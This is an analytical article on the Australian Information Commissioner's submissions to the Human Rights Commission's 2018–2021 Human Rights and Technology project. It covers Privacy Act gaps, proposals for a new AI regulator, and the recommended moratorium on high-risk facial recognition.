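# Angelene Falk's OAIC and the Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology project, 2018–2021

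## The two agencies, the project and the privacy law they started from

Between 2018 and 2020 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's national regulator of privacy and freedom of information, made three written submissions to the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission) for its public inquiry into human rights and new technology. Much of the inquiry concerned decisions that governments and companies make with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Both bodies worried about biased decisions, bad data and people never learning that software was used to make decisions about them. The OAIC, under Angelene Falk, thought the Privacy Act 1988 was the right place to start and would be adequate if Parliament filled its gaps. The Commission, however, concluded in 2021 that existing law was not enough for facial recognition in particular, and asked governments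 for a moratorium on high-risk uses. Australia had no AI-specific statute at the time, so whether to extend privacy law or write new law was a practical question.

### A regulator and an adviser

Parliament set up the OAIC in 2010 to combine privacy, freedom of information (public access to documents held by the federal government) and government information management in one agency. The OAIC enforces a privacy statute and can investigate a company or federal department, rule that it has broken the law, and ask the Federal Court to impose a penalty.

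Falk had been acting head of the office since March 2018. She took up both of its senior posts, Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner, on 16 August 2018, according to GovTechReview's *Australian Privacy Commissioner named* (2018). She remained Privacy Commissioner until February 2024 and Information Commissioner until 15 August 2024, according to the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, in *Appointment of the Australian Information Commissioner*.

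The Commission is Australia's national human rights institution. It is independent of government, and its work includes discrimination, refugees and counter-terrorism. It takes complaints of unlawful discrimination and tries to conciliate them, but it cannot impose a binding outcome. Edward Santow, who led the technology project and was one of its main authors, was Human Rights Commissioner from August 2016 to 28 July 2021, according to the Commission's *Former Human Rights Commissioner* page. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) made their *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* under section 11 of the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986, which lists the Commission's functions. These include advising the responsible minister on laws that Parliament should make, but governments do not have to act on the advice.

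The OAIC wrote as the enforcer of an existing law and had an obvious interest in how far that law reached, while the Commission wrote as an adviser and could recommend powers that no agency yet had. These roles partly explain the positions the two agencies took, but they don't show which was right.

### The project, 2018–2021

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Issues Paper* (2018) opened the consultation in July 2018. At the launch, iTnews' *Push to insert human rights into emerging tech* described a two-year project, with submissions due by 2 October, a discussion paper in early 2019 and a final report in late 2019. The project missed both 2019 dates, and the Commission's *Discussion Paper* (2019) appeared in December 2019, around when the final report had been due.

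A second consultation ran in between, on a White Paper the Commission wrote with the World Economic Forum, the international body known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Davis, Farthing and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mainly asked the public whether Australia needed an organisation to lead responsible innovation in AI. They called this hypothetical body the Responsible Innovation Organisation and left open whether it should be new or part of an existing agency. They also said that public concern had so far centred on privacy, while the effects of AI went well beyond it. The OAIC answered both points, as a privacy regulator had good reason to do.

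| Commission's paper | Date | OAIC's submission | Number in the final report's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues Paper | July 2018 | 19 October 2018 | 98 |
| White Paper | January 2019 | 19 June 2019 | 63 |
| Discussion Paper | December 2019 | 2020 | 108 |
| Final report | Letter of 1 March 2021; public on 27 May 2021 | – | – |

The final report has two dates because Santow sent it to the Attorney-General almost three months before its public release. In *Australia* (2021), G3ict, a group that promotes accessible technology, reprinted the Commission's press release with the words "released today" under the date 27 May 2021. Sadler reported in *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* that the report was tabled in Parliament on a Thursday afternoon, and 27 May was a Thursday.

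According to Farthing and colleagues, the consultation included roundtables with industry, civil society, academics and government, interviews with experts and decision makers, and written submissions in all three rounds. The submissions are numbered up to 119 for the Issues Paper, 63 for the White Paper and 108 for the Discussion Paper, or roughly 290 in all, including 31 that the Commission kept confidential. The OAIC was therefore one of many contributors, although few of the others were agencies with enforcement powers.

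The project also drew on a July 2020 Essential Research poll of 1,058 Australian adults. When asked about automated government decisions that affected them, 88% wanted reasons, 87% supported a right of appeal and 85% wanted to know that the decision was automated. Few people turn down a right when they aren't asked to give anything up for it, so the poll is better evidence of general unease than of how much delay or expense people would accept in return. The Australian Human Rights Commission's 2020–21 annual report called the project's recommendations "consensus-driven", although the OAIC had reservations.

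### The terms of the argument

The project's central term was "AI-informed decision making". Farthing and colleagues use it for a decision, or a process leading to one, in which AI is a material factor and which has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. A bank that refuses a loan largely because of a software-generated score has made an AI-informed decision, even if an employee signed the letter. A streaming service's film recommendation does not qualify, because it has no such effect on the viewer.

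The second condition borrows its wording from article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. But article 22 deals with decisions based solely on automated processing. The Commission required only that AI be a material factor, so it also covered the very common case where a person makes the final decision after seeing a machine's recommendation.

Facial recognition comes in two forms, and much of the later disagreement depends on the difference between them. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it compares the user's face with the owner's stored face before unlocking, and an airport gate does it when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. One-to-many recognition searches a database to identify a person who has made no claim about who they are. Shops use it to compare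 everyone who walks in with a gallery of suspected shoplifters, and police use it to check the faces in a crowd against a watchlist.

In one-to-many recognition, the system scans people who have not presented themselves for checking and may not know they are being scanned. A false match can also link a passer-by to someone else's record. Santow told the magazine Cosmos, in *What do we want?*, that this was the scenario that concerned the Commission. Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight* quotes the final report's statement that one-to-many systems pose a greater risk to human rights than one-to-one systems.

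### How the Privacy Act works

The Privacy Act covers "personal information", meaning information or an opinion about a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable. The Act implements the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (article 17), along with guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued in 1980. One of its stated objects is to balance individuals' privacy against the interests of the organisations that handle their data.

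Its core is a set of thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which cover the collection, storage, use and disclosure of personal information, as well as access and correction. The principles are less specific than detailed rules. For example, APP 11 requires a lender to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information it no longer needs, whereas a detailed rule might require it to delete loan applications after two years. The principles are also technology-neutral, so the same duties apply whether an organisation uses a filing cabinet or a neural network. The OAIC's *Submission on Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018) presents this as the Act's great advantage, since Parliament need not amend it for each new technology. However, the Act does not specify what counts as a "reasonable step" for a machine-learning system, so an organisation may not know whether it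 has complied until the regulator disagrees with it.

The OAIC's *Artificial intelligence governance and leadership white paper submission* (2019) linked seven of the thirteen principles to AI. The example of a bank building a model to score loan applicants illustrates what each of the seven does.

The bank may collect only the personal information that is reasonably necessary for its functions (APP 3), not everything that might later prove predictive. Collecting information includes creating it, so if the model infers from shopping records that an applicant is pregnant, the bank has collected a new and sensitive fact about her. The bank must also publish a clear privacy policy and have working systems for complying with the principles (APP 1), and must tell applicants why it is collecting their information (APP 5).

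The bank may generally use the data only for the purpose it was collected for, unless the customer consents or an exception applies (APP 6). If the bank gathered ten years of transaction records to run accounts, it would have to show that training a model on them fits within that purpose or an exception. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, up to date, complete and relevant (APP 10), which the OAIC singled out as an important safeguard for AI decisions. Applicants can ask to see the information the bank holds about them (APP 12) and have errors corrected (APP 13).

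Rights of access and correction allow an applicant whose file wrongly records a default to get the record fixed. But the privacy principles, as they stood during the project, gave nobody a right to learn that a model had helped make the decision, or why it had produced a low score. European law went further, as the OAIC acknowledged in 2019.

The Act gives stronger protection to "sensitive information", which includes health information and racial or ethnic origin. It also includes two categories relevant to facial recognition, biometric information for use in automated verification or identification and biometric templates, which are the numerical descriptions of a face or fingerprint that matching software compares. An ordinary photograph in a staff directory becomes biometric information when an organisation runs it through matching software, not merely because it shows a face. APP 3 generally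 requires an organisation to obtain consent before collecting sensitive information, in addition to meeting the test of necessity. One exception lets law enforcement bodies collect it without consent where they reasonably believe that their functions require it.

### What the OAIC can do about a breach

The OAIC can audit an organisation's handling of personal information, which the Act calls an assessment (section 33C). It investigates complaints from individuals and can open an investigation on its own initiative (sections 36 and 40). After an investigation, the Commissioner can make a formal finding, called a determination (section 52), which may direct the organisation to stop a practice, repair the damage or pay compensation. If the organisation ignores the determination, the matter has to go to court. For serious or repeated interferences with privacy, the Commissioner can ask the Federal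 Court for a civil penalty (section 80W). In 2018 the maximum for a company was $2.1 million, a small sum for a large technology firm.

The Commissioner can also add detail to the law by registering an enforceable "APP code", which sets out how one or more principles apply in practice and may impose extra duties. One such code, for federal government agencies, came into force on 1 July 2018. A code can apply to a single industry or, as the OAIC noted in 2018, to organisations that use a specified kind of technology. In theory, the regulator could therefore have introduced binding privacy rules for facial recognition or automated scoring without a new Act of Parliament, but only for organisations that the Privacy Act already covered.

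### Who falls outside the Act

The Act covers most federal government agencies and private organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million. Most Australian businesses are smaller than that, and section 6D exempts them unless they fall into certain categories, such as health service providers and businesses that trade in personal information. A pub with a turnover of $2 million could therefore scan its customers' faces at the door without having to follow the thirteen principles, as long as it didn't share the results. The Act also exempts registered political parties, the journalism of media organisations, and much of what employers do with staff records.

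The Privacy Act also does not cover state and territory authorities, including the state police forces and the Northern Territory's. It does cover the Australian Federal Police, which is a Commonwealth body, but an exception for law enforcement allows the force to collect biometric information without consent. State agencies are subject to state privacy law where it exists, and Western Australia had no general privacy statute during the project.

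This gap bore directly on the argument between the two agencies. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* lists the areas the Commission regarded as high-risk: policing and law enforcement, social security, and banking. Better principles and firmer enforcement could reach social security, which federal agencies run, and the banks, which are far above the turnover threshold. But state forces do most Australian policing. Parliament could improve the thirteen principles, but they would not bind a state police force unless it also changed who had to follow them.

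## The 2018 and 2019 submissions: privacy law first, and caution about a new regulator

Falk had held both of the OAIC's senior posts for about two months when she wrote to Santow on 19 October 2018. Her letter, signed with both titles, answers the Issues Paper's questions about human rights in new technology generally and in AI-informed decision making. The White Paper submission of June 2019 is unsigned and gives only the agency's name. Falk was responsible for it as head of the office, but nothing in it shows who wrote it.

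In the letter, Falk called the Privacy Act a strong basis for protecting personal information. She was also "particularly interested" in the Commission's plan to explore a new organisation for responsible innovation, though her office objected to part of that plan eight months later.

### What AI does with personal information

Falk listed seven ways in which AI could affect privacy. An invented lender can illustrate all of them.

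Suppose the lender buys supermarket loyalty-card records from a data broker and combines them with its own loan files. Falk's list starts with this kind of collation from many sources, including third parties. The lender's model links buying glucose test strips to slightly more missed repayments, and it marks one applicant as probably diabetic. The OAIC calls this "collection via creation". The label may also be wrong, since the applicant might be buying the strips for her father. Falk warned about decisions that rest on inferences from inaccurate data.

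The model can also embed bias. If the lender's staff used to turn down applicants from certain suburbs, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. The lender might later use its health flags to sell insurance, which nobody had in mind when the applicant signed up for a loyalty card. She has little chance of finding out that test strips counted against her, and the lender's staff may not know either. The lender may also keep all of this data for longer than usual in case it becomes useful.

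Falk thought the privacy principles gave a foundation for dealing with many of these problems, particularly through transparency, data quality and access rights. As the principles are written, the lender in the example should have checked the inference under APP 10 and generally needed the applicant's consent before making it. The applicant can also have her file corrected.

The principles are harder to apply to a scoring model, which can turn an applicant's purchases into a score without ever recording that she is diabetic. Falk did not discuss whether a lender has "collected" health information in that case. An applicant who asked for her file might see only a low score, with no obvious error to correct.

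Australia already had a large public example of bad inference. In July 2016 the Department of Human Services began the scheme that became known as Robodebt, matching welfare recipients' reported earnings against tax office records and sending debt letters where the two differed. The 2018 *Submission to the Human Rights and Technology Project* by the Australian Privacy Foundation, Queensland Council for Civil Liberties and Electronic Frontiers Australia puts the number of letters at over 230,000 in the first three months and cites estimates that 20–38% were wrong. The department was a federal agency, so APP 10 applied to it throughout, but the duty didn't prevent the errors. Falk's letter does not mention the scheme.

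### Remedies that come before a decision

Several of Falk's other remedies apply before a system makes any decisions. "Privacy by design" means building privacy protection into a project from the start. The lender, for instance, might decide not to buy shopping records. A privacy impact assessment is a structured way to make such decisions, in which staff trace how a project will affect people's privacy and recommend ways to reduce the harm. The code for federal agencies made these assessments compulsory for projects with a high privacy risk, while for private companies they were only good practice.

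Falk also recommended using de-identified data where possible. The Privacy Act stops applying to information once it no longer identifies anyone, so the test for de-identification matters a lot. The OAIC treated de-identification as risk management, "not an exact science", and required the risk of re-identification to be very low in the setting where people would use the data. Shopping records without names could still fail that test if the lender could match purchases and postcodes to its own customers. De-identification also helps mainly while the lender is training a model, because the lender has to know who an applicant is when it scores her.

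An enforceable code, Falk pointed out, could even cover a practice that the Act would otherwise exempt.

She was also considering trust marks, which are logos showing that a business has met a privacy standard. Singapore was piloting a mark valid for three years, and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner had launched another in 2018. Trust marks could help people who can't judge a company's data handling themselves, but only if the audit behind the logo is thorough. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2019), a Canadian non-profit, warned in its White Paper submission that certification could be "only a hollow affirmation". It gave the example of a common cybersecurity certificate that may cover only some parts of a system, with those parts listed in a document that is usually confidential.

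### Notice and consent in practice

Falk cited the OAIC's 2017 survey of community attitudes, which found that 69% of Australians were more concerned about their online privacy than five years earlier, and that only 29% normally read online privacy policies. The OAIC assessed the policies of government bodies and businesses and found a median length of 3,413 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. The survey also found that 58% of people did not know they could ask for access to their personal information, and 47% did not know where to report its misuse.

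These figures are awkward for a system that relies on notice and consent, because most people who click "agree" haven't read what they are agreeing to, and most don't know about the access right that would let them check afterwards. Falk's answer was better notices, such as short videos, privacy dashboards and "just-in-time" messages that appear when an app wants a particular piece of data. These would help where the organisation knows what it wants the data for, but they can't describe a use nobody has thought of yet, a risk Falk herself listed. The Australian Privacy Foundation, Queensland Council for Civil Liberties and Electronic Frontiers Australia had made this objection 17 days earlier, asking whether anyone can really consent to an undefined future purpose.

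The figures undermine the Privacy Act less than they might seem to, because much of the Act doesn't depend on consent. The lender must collect only what it reasonably needs and keep its records accurate, whether or not anyone reads its privacy policy. But consent is the main safeguard for sensitive information, which includes the inferred diabetes.

By June 2019 the OAIC was itself stressing the limits of consent. In a submission on a proposed AI ethics framework to the federal industry department and Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, the OAIC (2019) said that organisations using AI might struggle to obtain consent that was voluntary, informed, current and specific. It added that collecting unnecessary information could break the law even when the person had agreed. It also said that individuals could manage their own privacy only if organisations were accountable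 too, and that independent audits would shift some of the burden onto organisations. This seems a better response to the survey than shorter notices, but it makes enforcement more important, because customers who don't read privacy policies are unlikely to notice when a company breaks them.

### The argument against a second regulator

The White Paper's Responsible Innovation Organisation was one possible enforcer. Davis and colleagues outlined what it might do without endorsing a particular design. Several of the powers they listed resembled those the OAIC already had.

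| Possible power of the new organisation | Closest power the OAIC held |
|---|---|
| Hold inquiries and obtain evidence | Audit organisations and investigate breaches |
| Write standards or codes, monitor compliance, impose fines | Register privacy codes, issue guidelines, ask a court for penalties |
| Decide complaints about AI-informed decisions and order remedies | Investigate privacy complaints and make determinations |
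| Advise government on data law and on buying AI systems | Examine proposed laws that may affect privacy |
| Certify AI products that respect human rights | No close equivalent |
| Evaluate data sets to reduce bias | No close equivalent |

The OAIC (2019) argued in its White Paper submission that a new regulator with similar powers, working under a scheme that overlapped with the Privacy Act, could duplicate regulation, fragment privacy protection, and create uncertainty for organisations and the public. It had grounds for expecting an overlap, because Davis and colleagues had used the Privacy Commissioner's power to seek court penalties as a model for the new body.

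The invented lender shows how each problem might arise. Both regulators could investigate the same scoring model, at twice the cost. One might accept the use of loyalty-card data because the model was fair overall, while the other found that the lender had collected the data unlawfully, so the applicant's protection would depend on which regulator handled her case. The lender would not know which standard its next model had to meet. The applicant would have to work out where to complain, which nearly half the Australian population already did not know.

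The OAIC said only that these things could happen, and it gave no example of overlapping regulators causing harm. Its argument also applies only where both bodies would supervise how the same organisations handle personal information. A new regulator for small businesses or state police would duplicate very little, because the Privacy Act generally did not cover them.

The other difficulty is discrimination. The OAIC argued that complying with privacy law can reduce discrimination, and that the data quality principle could help with poor training data. This is true when the bias comes from bad data, but a lender can hold accurate, lawfully collected records of where its applicants live and still build a model that disadvantages an ethnic minority. Davis and colleagues wanted an organisation that could deal with such cases, and with effects of AI that have little to do with privacy, such as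 those on work and democratic institutions. The OAIC showed that some of the proposed powers already existed, but not that they were wide enough.

### The British model

The OAIC saw a possible benefit in a new organisation that would lead research, coordinate work across government and industry, and give regulators technical expertise. It thought either a new or an existing body could do this, provided that regulators with relevant expertise were closely involved.

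Its suggested model was the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government but did not regulate anyone. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) gave the centre three functions: to analyse risks and gaps in regulation, agree and explain best practice, and advise the government on what to do. In the lender's case, the centre could have studied the use of shopping data in credit scoring and told ministers that the law had a gap, but it could not have ordered the lender to stop. Most respondents to the British consultation also thought the centre should not become a regulator.

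The centre's weakness, though, was its dependence on the British government. Under the government's plan, it began as an advisory committee of a department, whose civil servants staffed it, and its chair had to agree the annual work programme with the minister. The government promised to give it a basis in statute later but never did.

In September 2021 Whittingdale (2021), the minister responsible for data, announced changes to the role and advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) because, he said, responsible innovation needed "more active support". Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* later reported that the independent board had been disbanded without a public announcement. The government then renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption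 Unit* said the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately. In January 2025 the department divided the unit's work among other teams, as Murray (2025) confirmed to Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*.

The OAIC could not have foreseen this in June 2019, when the centre was only months old. Governments can weaken regulators too, but an adviser without its own statute depends heavily on the ministers it advises. The OAIC's submission did not discuss how an Australian version would stay independent.

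### The case for a separate body

Others who responded to the White Paper wanted something stronger. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed an independent organisation that could demand access to the details of an AI system after a complaint or a reasonable suspicion of a breach. It would also be able to impose fines, obtain injunctions and bar a company from the market. The institute reasoned that AI cuts across industries, while each existing regulator covers only part of the economy.

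The institute said the enforcement powers would require either a specific AI law or safeguards against duplicate proceedings and "forum shopping", in which a company seeks out the friendliest regulator. It shared the OAIC's worry about overlap but thought good drafting could deal with it. This seems plausible, since two agencies can agree on who takes which cases, and the UK government expected its centre to publish any formal agreements with other bodies.

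Lindsay, Clarke and Greenleaf (2019), in *Does AI Need Governance?*, made a different case for separation. They argued that no Australian policy body both had permanent, high-level expertise in AI and was free of a possible conflict of interest from promoting industry. They wanted a publicly funded, stand-alone organisation with a limited lifespan, which would mainly help Australians contribute to standards and ethics. They thought it should have no part in promoting innovation, and that "Responsible Innovation Organisation" was a completely inappropriate title.

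Their proposal would not have created a rival enforcement body, so the OAIC's objection hardly applies to it. The proposal does count against the OAIC's choice of the British centre as a model, because that centre had to support both ethics and innovation. Charities and academics had warned the UK government in 2018 about a possible tension between the two, and the centre was later given a name that includes the word "adoption".

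The OAIC had an institutional interest in the question. A second regulator could have taken over some of its cases and weakened its claim to funding. The OAIC's alternative, a stronger Privacy Act, would have given it more to enforce. Its view is therefore worth comparing with those of people who had no stake in its powers, some of whom reached the same conclusion.

The University of Queensland Centre for Policy Futures' *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum's 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2019) supported a small new organisation with a remit that extended to genetic technology. But it opposed having that organisation investigate complaints or issue fines, partly because such work would make the organisation large and slow. It argued that privacy should stay with an "appropriately resourced" OAIC. The centre had no interest of its own in protecting the OAIC's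 role, though it did have other interests because it led a large research collaboration on responsible innovation.

The word "resourced" matters because the case against duplicating a regulator's powers is much weaker if that regulator can't afford to use them. The OAIC did not discuss its own budget in its White Paper submission. The Australian Privacy Foundation, Queensland Council for Civil Liberties and Electronic Frontiers Australia included a part headed "Captive Regulator: Ineffective Federal Privacy Commissioner?" in their 2018 response to the Issues Paper, but still recommended more funding so that the OAIC could carry out its statutory functions.

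### From watching European law to borrowing from it

The OAIC left open whether the Privacy Act needed additions. When Falk wrote in October 2018, the European Union's GDPR had applied for less than five months. She mentioned its rights on automated decisions and said the OAIC was monitoring how the regulation worked to assess whether Australia could adopt any of it. In June 2019 the OAIC named specific rights for further consideration.

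Several GDPR rights concern automated decisions. In the hypothetical loan case, the GDPR would require the lender to tell the applicant that software had made the decision and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. With some exceptions, she could also refuse to let software alone make such an important decision. Australian privacy law gave her none of these rights.

The OAIC also raised the right to erasure. Under APP 11, the lender judged when it no longer needed the applicant's information. A right to erasure would let the applicant ask for deletion herself, although the European right has exceptions.

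The remaining two suggestions were compulsory impact assessments for high-risk uses of data and an express duty to build in data protection "by design and by default". In 2018 Falk had recommended impact assessments and privacy by design mainly as good practice. In 2019 the OAIC asked whether they should be legal duties for everyone the Act covered. This is the largest change between the two submissions, and it implies that the OAIC accepted encouragement might not be enough.

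The OAIC was still cautious, saying that these rights "may merit further consideration" without asking Parliament to adopt any of them. The change was not a response to the White Paper. The OAIC had already called for a review of privacy law during the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms, and five days after the White Paper submission it gave the industry department much the same list. It preferred to fill gaps in the existing Act. For instance, Parliament could strengthen APPs 1 and 5 if algorithms needed to be more transparent. Putting privacy law first therefore depended on amendments that Parliament had not yet made.

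By mid-2019 the OAIC had told the Commission a good deal about algorithms and regulators, but nothing about facial recognition, the technology on which the two agencies would later differ most. The subject does not appear in the main text of either submission to the Commission, or in any of the 55 footnotes to the 2018 letter. Davis and colleagues had already listed it among the breakthroughs that AI was making possible, and the Australian Privacy Foundation, Queensland Council for Civil Liberties and Electronic Frontiers Australia had asked for a dedicated Biometrics Commissioner. The OAIC came closest to the subject in its submission to the industry department, where it named biometric information and biometric templates as kinds of sensitive information that might be relevant to AI.

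## The 2020 submission and the 2021 final report: agreement and disagreement

In Proposal 11 of its December 2019 Discussion Paper, the Commission asked the Australian Government for a legal moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on individuals, until "an appropriate legal framework" was in place. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2020) wanted the framework to include robust human rights protections and the government to consult expert bodies on it, including the Commission and the OAIC. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission wants moratorium on expanding facial recognition* called this an interim ban. In Proposal 4, the Commission asked for a statutory tort that would let people sue over serious invasions of privacy.

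The OAIC replied with a submission in 2020. This account of it relies on the final report, in which Farthing and colleagues cite pages 5, 8 and 10. They quote one passage, on technical expertise, and paraphrase the other points they cite in a sentence or less each. These short paraphrases give the OAIC's position on facial recognition but not its reasoning.

### Where the OAIC stood on a moratorium

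According to Farthing and colleagues, the OAIC highlighted the privacy safeguards that already applied to facial recognition and welcomed further consultation on reform. They also cite the OAIC as one of seven submitters worried about mass surveillance, but don't list it among either the supporters or the opponents of the moratorium.

The seven that worried about surveillance did not all support the moratorium. Two of them, the Commonwealth Bank and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, opposed even a limited one.

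The OAIC's absence from the list of supporters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the list is incomplete. In *Facial Recognition Technology, Privacy and Administrative Law*, Aniulis (2022) names ten supporters of Proposal 11, seven of whom are not among the nine the Commission lists. One of the seven is the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy in that state's public sector. Still, Aniulis does not name the OAIC either, and the Commission gave the OAIC's view its own sentence after describing both sides, so the OAIC probably took no side. The Victorian office's support suggests that a privacy regulator could have backed a pause and that the OAIC's neutrality was a choice.

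Among the supporters, the digital rights group Access Now argued that public surveillance was neither a necessary nor a proportionate way to prevent crime. It feared that mistaken matches would especially affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The Castan Centre for Human Rights Law at Monash University expected some racial groups to be misidentified more often and therefore to face more police scrutiny. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, also backed a limited moratorium.

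Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills replied that a moratorium could cause uncertainty and slow the technology's adoption, disadvantaging Australian citizens and industry. Yet in June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its own facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Those limits were voluntary and covered only police, but they suggest that companies could accept a pause on high-risk uses. The consultancy KPMG questioned whether a limited moratorium would have the desired effect, since organisations were already using the technology.

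### What the Commission recommended

The Commission kept the moratorium and widened it.

| | Proposal 11 (2019) | Recommendation 20 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Australian Government | Federal, state and territory governments |
| Technology | Facial recognition | Facial recognition and other biometric technology |
| Uses | Decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on individuals | The same decisions, plus situations that carry a high risk to human rights, with policing as an example |
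| End | Once an appropriate legal framework is in place | Once the legislation in Recommendation 19 takes effect |

Recommendation 19 called on the same governments to legislate on facial recognition and other biometric technology. The legislation was to protect human rights expressly, cover the same uses as the moratorium, and follow in-depth consultation with the community, industry and expert bodies such as the Commission and the OAIC. The recommendation did not name the OAIC, or any other body, as the enforcer of the new law.

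The moratorium would not cover ordinary uses. A phone's failure to recognise its owner is a brief annoyance, and Farthing and colleagues treat even one-to-many recognition in a café's payment system as less risky than the same technology in policing. But the wording does not exempt one-to-one matching as a category. If a welfare agency used a face match to decide whether someone could claim a payment, the decision could well have a significant effect on that person, in which case the moratorium would apply.

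The pause also had no end date. Australia has nine federal, state and territory governments, and Recommendation 20 does not specify whether the pause would end in a state that had passed its law while others had not. If a parliament never legislated, the pause could last indefinitely, which would at least give agencies that wanted the technology a reason to press for the law.

### Three reasons existing law fell short

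The Commission accepted that regulating a specific technology is generally difficult and undesirable, a view close to Falk's in 2018. It made an exception for high-risk fields, such as gene technology and aviation, where the law often governs both the technology and its use. Australia had also made exceptions for surveillance. Aniulis notes that specific legislation governed DNA and fingerprint matching, satellite tracking and telecommunications interception, but not facial recognition. A dedicated statute for facial recognition would have been consistent with Australian practice.

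The Commission agreed that privacy and discrimination law gave some general protection, but found it inadequate, partly because one-to-many systems made many errors and their error rates varied with skin colour, gender and disability. Farthing and colleagues cite an independent review of police trials in London in 2018 and 2019, in which the software produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible, and four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, of whom the software had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

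These are small numbers from another country, and software improves, but better software would solve only part of the problem. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the OAIC had held up as a model, concluded that the distribution of false matches also depends on who is on the watch list and who walks past the camera, even if the algorithm has no built-in bias. The Privacy Act's accuracy principle addresses errors by organisations that the Act covers, but a right to correct a record is not much use to someone whom police have already stopped in the street.

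The Commission's next reason contradicted the OAIC most directly. Agencies had trialled one-to-many recognition in policing, education and service delivery, mostly on real people in live settings where mistakes were hard to undo. The Commission concluded that existing legislation had not been "an effective brake". This was its least developed argument, because it did not separate trials that privacy law failed to cover from trials that the law covered but nobody challenged. New legislation would help with gaps in coverage, but a better-funded regulator may be all that is needed where the law already applied.

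The remaining reason was cumulative surveillance. One more camera outside a station may be reasonable, but enough cameras connected to facial recognition could follow a person across a city. The Commission feared that Australians would give up their privacy gradually and irreversibly. The privacy principles are poorly suited to this problem because they apply to each organisation's handling of information, and no single organisation may be responsible for the overall effect. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, and it is the closest to the OAIC's own concern, which the Commission cited from the same page of the OAIC's submission as the remarks about existing safeguards.

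A British case complicates the argument. South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner present both times, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had no lawful authority to use the technology as it did, because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. The force had also never checked whether the software was biased.

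Bridges offers only limited support for the OAIC's preference for existing law. Britain had no facial recognition statute, so Bridges won under general privacy and equality laws that bound the police. Australia had no federal human rights act to bind the police in the same way, although Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory had their own acts.

### A police watch list and a shop door

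If a state police force checked the faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people, any federal safeguards the OAIC had in mind would not protect them, because the Privacy Act does not cover state police. State privacy law might protect the people in the crowd, where it existed.

Recommendation 20 would cover the search, since it explicitly includes policing and is addressed to state governments. Proposal 11 was addressed only to the federal government, which does not run the state police forces. The moratorium would apply even if an officer confirmed each match, because AI need only be a material factor in the decision. The drawback is that the moratorium might also stop police from using the technology to search for a missing child. Farthing and colleagues count finding missing people among the technology's benefits, but the recommendation contains no exception for it.

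Suppose a large hardware chain compares every customer's face with a gallery of suspected shoplifters. The Privacy Act applies in full, so the chain must reasonably need the face templates and must generally have consent from everyone who walks in, including the great majority who match no one in the gallery. A sign at the entrance is poor evidence of consent if the only alternative is to shop elsewhere. In the OAIC's December 2020 views on privacy reform, Falk objected to lengthy notices offered "on a take-it-or-leave-it basis" (OAIC, 2020).

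The OAIC could investigate the chain and order it to stop. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition guidance for Australia addresses privacy in retail environments* reported that the OAIC later issued guidance on this use of the technology. The OAIC's later enforcement would also test how far the Act applied. The Commission had also used the OAIC's 2020 survey as evidence that most Australians were uncomfortable with shops collecting their biometric information.

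It is less clear that the moratorium would apply to the chain. Recommendation 20 is not limited to government, although iTnews described the moratorium as a ban on high-risk government decisions. It is hard to say whether a customer suffers a "similarly significant" effect when a guard follows him or asks him to leave. For most customers the system finds no match, so there is no decision, although the chain has still scanned their faces.

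The recommendation's reference to a high risk to human rights might cover the scanning itself. But the Commission's explanation limits the moratorium to decisions that affect legal or similarly significant rights. On that reading, the chain could keep scanning as long as no such decision followed from a match.

Falk had noted the vagueness of this test in the OAIC's *Privacy Act Review*, her submission of 11 December 2020 to the federal government's review of the Act. She generally supported the Commission's definition of AI-informed decision making, and preferred it to the European rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which had caused uncertainty. But she found "similarly significant" uncertain too. She suggested adding a list of examples like those in draft American laws, such as lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment and health care. The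 list was not meant to be complete, but it did not include entry to a shop.

The Privacy Act therefore covered the hardware chain but not the state police, whom the moratorium would cover. The moratorium might not cover the chain, and a corner shop with turnover below the Act's threshold might not be covered by either.

### Bans inside the Privacy Act

Falk's December submission also went well beyond existing safeguards. She recommended extra duties for some risky practices and "no-go zones" for those so harmful that the law should prohibit them even if the person had agreed. She suggested full or partial prohibitions on practices including profiling children, inappropriate monitoring through people's phones, scraping personal information from online platforms, and certain uses of AI to make decisions about individuals. She did not list facial recognition by name.

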